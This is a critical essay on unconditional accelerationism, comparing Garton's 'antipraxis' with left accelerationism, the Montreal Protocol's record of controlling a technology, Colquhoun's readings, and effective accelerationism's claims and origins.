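Srnicek and Williams open their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* with the breakdown of the climate, which they consider the gravest of several threats. They argue that political forms inherited from the age of the nation-state are inadequate to these threats. Garton could accept nearly all of that, but he disagrees with them about whether people could build something better.

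They argue that the attempt is worthwhile because nobody knows what technology could do once capitalism stopped confining it. In the passages that Wielgosz quotes, they say that this confinement has been most obvious since the 1970s and that the left needs "sociotechnical hegemony" to end it. The manifesto calls for experiment and for plans that change as planners discover their effects, which does not require the all-seeing planner whom Berger attacks. One of its models is Cybersyn, the network that Beer helped to design in Chile in the early 1970s to connect factories with the government. The coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn how well it would have worked over time, so Cybersyn shows that their idea of planning is flexible but not that it succeeds.

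They also have a good answer to "Let go", which is that other people will not let go. One reader of Berger's post warned that if accelerationists leave the process undirected, somebody else will try to steer it without their knowledge. Companies already choose which technologies to fund and governments choose which to subsidise, so an activist who lets go cedes influence to them. Berger replied that critics who complain of ceding power to alien forces have missed the point, since according to U/acc those forces already have it. His reply is consistent, but it assumes what he needs to prove.

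Left accelerationists have not won hegemony anywhere, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, sees very few of them remaining. This is only weak evidence for Garton's argument, because most small intellectual movements fade, and we can learn little about what people in office can do from a movement that never held office.

### Three claims and the ozone layer

Antipraxis combines three claims that can be true or false separately: nobody can steer the whole process, political actions miss their intended effects, and no political duties follow. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a test case for them, because its signatories set out to control a technology together. The comparison is this report's, not Garton's or Berger's.

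Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first they promised only to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but in 1990 and 1992 they tightened the terms, so that rich countries had to stop production almost entirely by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and could draw on a fund to help pay for the change. The treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most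 of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The ozone treaty does not refute the claim that nobody can steer the whole process. Governments redirected one part of the chemical industry, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, went on to sell the replacements. Garton could say that capital simply found a way around the ban. But the treaty's negotiators wanted to save the ozone layer, not to end capitalism, and the ozone layer is recovering. Berger's prediction that collective intervention will become all but impossible looks too strong, at least for problems of this kind. Land's worry about time also looks too strong, since governments agreed on a treaty about two years after the discovery of the Antarctic losses.

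The claim that actions miss their intended effects also fails as a general rule, although the treaty did have unwanted effects. The replacements included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap heat. Over a century, the most common HFC warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments therefore amended the treaty to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over the following decades. Then in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Each time, scientists noticed the problem and governments responded, roughly as Land's thermostat does but much more slowly.

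CFCs were an easy case because a few companies made most of them, substitutes were within reach, and the largest producers could hope to profit from the switch. Fossil fuels are connected to almost everything people make or move, and their record supports Garton's argument much more strongly. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. The two cases suggest that a technology becomes harder to control as it acquires more connections. This lesson is more cautious than Berger's and closer to Ashby's.

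Neither case can settle whether political duties follow, because that depends on what people owe one another. If Garton means only that a description of capitalism does not establish what anyone should do, he is right, but the same is true of a description of cholera, and doctors still have duties to their patients. He appears to claim more, since he writes of overthrowing "normative commandments". To support that claim, he would have to show that people owe nothing unless they can control the whole process in which they act. Ordinarily, a duty lapses only when the act it requires is impossible. For example, an environment minister in 1987 could have voted to ban a propellant even without the power to change the direction of modern capitalism.

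## How others used these ideas, and the comparison with effective accelerationism

Few people have used Garton's work, and those who did usually wanted something from it that he had declined to offer, such as a way to live or a strategy for the left. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared five years later and repeated several of his claims about control, though its main statement of principles doesn't mention him.

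### Becoming worthy of the process

Colquhoun (Xenogothic) has been Garton's most persistent reader. In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), Colquhoun complained that people still confused antipraxis with doing nothing, and tried to explain what it involves, starting from an essay by Deleuze on instincts and institutions. Deleuze argues that animals satisfy their instincts directly from their surroundings, while people also invent artificial means of satisfaction, such as marriage for sexual desire and property for greed. Colquhoun takes praxis to mean action that a party or other institution has approved, and antipraxis to mean "de-institutionalised practice".

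Marriage is also Colquhoun's example of how change happens. Over the last century people found many ways of living outside marriage, and it lost some of its influence. Colquhoun thinks nobody could turn that history into instructions, and concludes that people should follow their instincts and let institutions adapt. The example is doubtful, because campaigners spent decades fighting for easier divorce, legal contraception and same-sex marriage, often through political parties and courts.

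Colquhoun sums up the attitude as "make yourself worthy of the process". This adapts a theme from Deleuze's *The Logic of Sense* (1969), which borrows the Stoic idea that people cannot choose what happens to them, only how they meet it. Deleuze's example was Joë Bousquet, a French poet paralysed by a war wound in 1918, who came to regard the wound as something he had been born to embody. Colquhoun asks for a similar attitude to capitalism, and quotes Mark Fisher's comparison of the economy to the weather, which experts can forecast and profit from but cannot change. Fisher saw that the comparison is odd, since there would have been no financial crisis in 2008 without human beings. It also understates how much governments can change the economy, since that year they rescued banks that would otherwise have failed.

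Colquhoun openly disagrees with Garton on some points, saying that his position sounds "woefully nihilistic" and that his hostility to Srnicek and Williams is part of a story others have told in the pair's absence. Their difference over commandments may matter more. "Make yourself worthy" is an instruction about how to live, whereas Garton wanted to overthrow commandments, and someone who does as she wills need not worry about being worthy of anything. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Colquhoun recalled that other unconditional accelerationists had mostly rejected this Stoic figure as too humanist.

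The *U/Acc Primer* departs further from Garton. It compares a praxis of accelerationism to a praxis of gravity, apparently to suggest that the idea is absurd, although engineers do use the theory of gravity without hoping to abolish gravity. Yet the primer closes with four aims that amount to an unusual programme, including countering the artistic conservatism of radical politics and hastening the break-up of the human subject as we know it.

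The primer's claim that U/acc underlies all the other strands also fits Garton poorly. His March 2017 statement, "Acceleration Without Conditions", presents U/acc as a rival to the left and right versions. He accuses Srnicek and Williams of mistaking the advance of capital for neoliberalism, a mere passing ideology, and so disputes their description of capitalism as well as the politics they add to it.

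Colquhoun's example of "letting go" is *Gender Accelerationism: A Blackpaper*, by n1x. It compares trans women with artificial intelligence because both have to "pass". Trans women have to pass as women who were not born male, and machines have to pass as human in Alan Turing's test. Turing, a gay man, knew about passing from his own life. n1x expects technology to free femininity from the work of reproducing humanity, as the future begins to produce itself faster than people can. Nobody directs this change, which fits Garton's theory, but n1x hopes for a definite outcome. The theory allows her to pursue that outcome but gives her no reason to expect success.

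### Withdrawal, patchwork and the left

The blogger who excerpted *Leviathan Rots* for Synthetic Zero connected it with Max Stirner, the nineteenth-century German philosopher of egoism, and credited Garton with seeing the connection first. Stirner distinguished revolutionaries, who want to take over the state, from insurrectionists, who realise that it depends on their submission and stop submitting. On this reading, individuals dissolve the state by withdrawing from it, which might mean emigrating, refusing to obey, or retreating into secret societies, cults and monasteries.

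This gives indifferent people a definite way to weaken a state, which *Leviathan Rots* does not. But in Garton's text the pressure on the state comes from mass processes, and individual withdrawal is much weaker. A government can lose the loyalty of many citizens and still collect tax from their wages. Monasteries are a particularly awkward example because they illustrate Weber's rule about sects so well. Medieval monks who had withdrawn from society ended up with written rules, abbots, estates and tenants.

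Cave Complex also included *Leviathan Rots* in its anthology *Patchwork, A Reader*, as the twelfth of eighteen items, alongside Yarvin's proposal, four entries by Land and an essay by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Garton was a critic of patchwork among several of its admirers, so his inclusion shows that they took the essay seriously but is little evidence of his politics.

The anthology opens with "The Coming Anarchy" (1994) by the American journalist Robert Kaplan, which bears directly on Garton's thesis. Kaplan described West African governments that had lost control of their own territory, and warned readers not to count on the Ivory Coast still existing in 2025. He was right to expect trouble, since rebels held the north of the country for years after 2002, but the state survived and recovered the territory. Kaplan at least made a testable forecast, which Garton never did.

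Academics have made little use of Garton's work. Wielgosz, who was a third-year philosophy student when his Polish article appeared, wants to use antipraxis for left-wing emancipation. He thinks the left should stop relying mainly on strikes, demonstrations and parties, and should look for possibilities within capitalism that people could use creatively, especially in art, science and online life. He hopes to reprogram some of the system's mechanisms and influence their development, without seizing them as left accelerationists would. Garton denies that people have this kind of influence over the process as a whole, so Wielgosz has returned, without saying so, to trying to steer it on a smaller scale.

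Ed Berger drew instead on Garton's historical interests, in a comment reproduced in Xenogothic's *Accelerationism and Ideological Breakdown* in December 2021. By the time Berger made the comment, as Xenogothic later complained, many people knew accelerationism mainly as a strategy of white supremacists who try to provoke wider conflict. Berger compared its fate with that of Georges Sorel. He credited "Vince G." with the view that Sorel's reputation as an irrational enthusiast for violence came from liberal intellectuals of the Cold War. Sorel had studied the myths that move people to act, and had sided with one of them, the workers' general strike. His right-wing admirers kept the idea of myth but abandoned the workers' cause. Berger thinks something similar has happened to accelerationism, because both its violent followers and its critics have treated an analysis as a political programme.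 His mention of "Vince G." also strengthens the case that Garton is the Cambridge student who wrote on Sorel.

### What effective accelerationists believe

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that a user called Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and that the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists want AI companies to be more cautious.

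The first manifesto had ten points. RealClearBooks' *Where Has the Left's Technological Audacity Gone?* (2025) quotes its promise of "the next evolution of consciousness", and Studio Dirt quotes its claim that technology and capital together "cannot be stopped". In July 2022 Jezos's newsletter published the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The *Notes* begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and disperse energy. They argue that life does this well, that intelligence does it better, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They therefore urge people to follow the "will of the universe".

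The *Notes* also borrow a theorem from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of an economy's firms, by size, grow at 10 per cent a year and the other half at 2 per cent. Average growth is 6 per cent. After a year the faster firms make up a little more of the economy, so the average rises to about 6.15 per cent. If every firm had grown at 6 per cent, the average would have stayed at 6 per cent. The *Notes* conclude that governments should protect variety and that heavy regulation, which reduces it, slows progress.

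The arithmetic is sound, but "fitness" here only means growth, so a cigarette company that outgrows a hospital counts as fitter. The physics has a similar gap. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than the forest did, but that doesn't make the fire desirable.

### Advocates, benefits and agency

Garton and the effective accelerationists disagree most clearly about whether acceleration needs advocates. The *Notes* aim to "help its acceleration", and the investor Joe Lonsdale writes that Verdon started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to people who distrust technology. Someone can consistently believe that a process is unstoppable and that opponents can delay it. But if regulation can delay it, elections matter, and some supporters have acted accordingly. After Donald Trump won in 2024, Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name. In June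 2017, Garton held that supporters of acceleration were free to campaign but had no special reason to. He had been less detached that March, when he wrote that the unconditional accelerationist "celebrates and intensifies the fire of modernity".

Effective accelerationists disagree about how much human benefit matters. In a reply to a critic, which Xenogothic quotes, the technology investor Garry Tan said that the movement wants "as much human abundance as possible". The *Notes*, by contrast, state no particular allegiance to biological life and predict that intelligence will move to other materials so that it can spread to the stars. Garton accepted in 2017 that humanity's condition had improved overall and scolded the left for having no answer to this. But he treated the improvement as a fact about the past, and mocked the right accelerationists' faith in an "ever-improving transhumanism".

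A commenter under the *Notes* showed the weakness in e/acc's argument by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Nobody would accept this reasoning, even if every statement about nutrients were true. An unconditional accelerationist could make the same objection, since Garton also separated describing a process from telling people what to do about it.

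The two views are closest on agency. The *Notes* argue that planners rely on models too simple for a chaotic society, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that accurate control is "practically impossible". Berger had said much the same in 2017. Both views leave individuals free to experiment but deny that governments can manage the result. But e/acc treats the engineer or founder as a hero, while Garton gives that person a sense of irony instead. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) attributes to the movement the slogan "accelerate or die", which presents humanity with a choice that Garton thought humanity as a whole did not have.

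### Whether U/acc was a precursor

The case for calling U/acc a precursor rests on these resemblances and on timing. Years before e/acc began, Garton and Berger argued on the same platform that capitalism is too complex to control. The *Notes* grew out of public and private conversations, so some influence may be undocumented.

The available sources trace e/acc to Land and others rather than to Garton. The *Notes* credit Land in a footnote for treating capitalism as a form of intelligence, and name neither Garton nor U/acc. Mother Jones also puts Land first among e/acc's academic forerunners. According to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, the investor Marc Andreessen, who has endorsed e/acc, lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Andreessen's list also includes Hayek, Nietzsche and Marinetti, who all figured in U/acc's arguments, but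 not Garton. One supporter, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, traces the movement instead to the mailing lists where the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, discussed mind uploading and settling space.

Shared sources are enough to explain the resemblance, since anyone who has read Land on capitalism and Hayek on planning could arrive at most of what the two movements have in common. E/acc also takes the position on the state that Garton opposed. Another footnote in the *Notes* describes an imagined archipelago of "network states" competing for members and capital, which is close to Yarvin's patchwork. Garton's work came first, and e/acc's founders may have known it, but the evidence indicates that the two movements drew on common sources, not that e/acc developed from U/acc.

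Colquhoun wants to distinguish e/acc more sharply from earlier forms of accelerationism. Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast episode with Colquhoun, is subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros", and the accompanying post describes e/acc as market optimism rebranded, with the revolutionary sentiment removed. That criticism is fair when e/acc is compared with Mark Fisher, who wanted to get beyond capitalism. It distinguishes e/acc less clearly from Garton, whose antipraxis also promised no revolution.

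### Noys and the corpse

In the preface to a new edition of his book *Malign Velocities*, which e-flux published in November 2025, Noys called accelerationism a corpse. He was thinking mainly of people who hoped technology would carry them past capitalism, a description that fits Srnicek and Williams much better than Land or Garton. He also wrote that reports of its death were exaggerated, because right accelerationism lives on among violent racists and in e/acc. Noys argued that the movement failed because it never examined technology closely. He thought it had replaced the fear of machines with a love of them and, under Nietzsche's influence, turned technology into a mythic force.

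Garton is open to this criticism. He wrote in 2017 that Frankenstein was the figure determining the West's course. He named trade, social media and artificial intelligence as tools that overthrow their masters, but did not explain how any of them does this.

Colquhoun, a member of the old circle, had written two years before Noys's preface, "I personally remain an accelerationist". Others have noticed a revival of interest, though mostly in Land. In late 2025 Spike Art Magazine found him "suddenly everywhere", from the *Financial Times* to Tucker Carlson's show. The Paris End wrote in 2026 that progress in AI had made accelerationism "somewhat mainstream", but agreed with Noys that the left version had faded. In the introduction to *The No-Human Future* (2026), the writer Vincent Lê, a different person from Garton, described two dominant forms of accelerationism, one that dreams of a white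 ethnostate and one that expects technology to bring something close to paradise. Lê thinks both are wrong, and neither resembles U/acc.

Garton's account of accelerationism as a sensation suggests another reply to Noys. If the feeling of being overtaken comes with industrial capitalism, it can outlast any group of bloggers, and people who have never heard of Land may feel it when they use a new AI system. But they can feel this without accepting anything Garton said about control.
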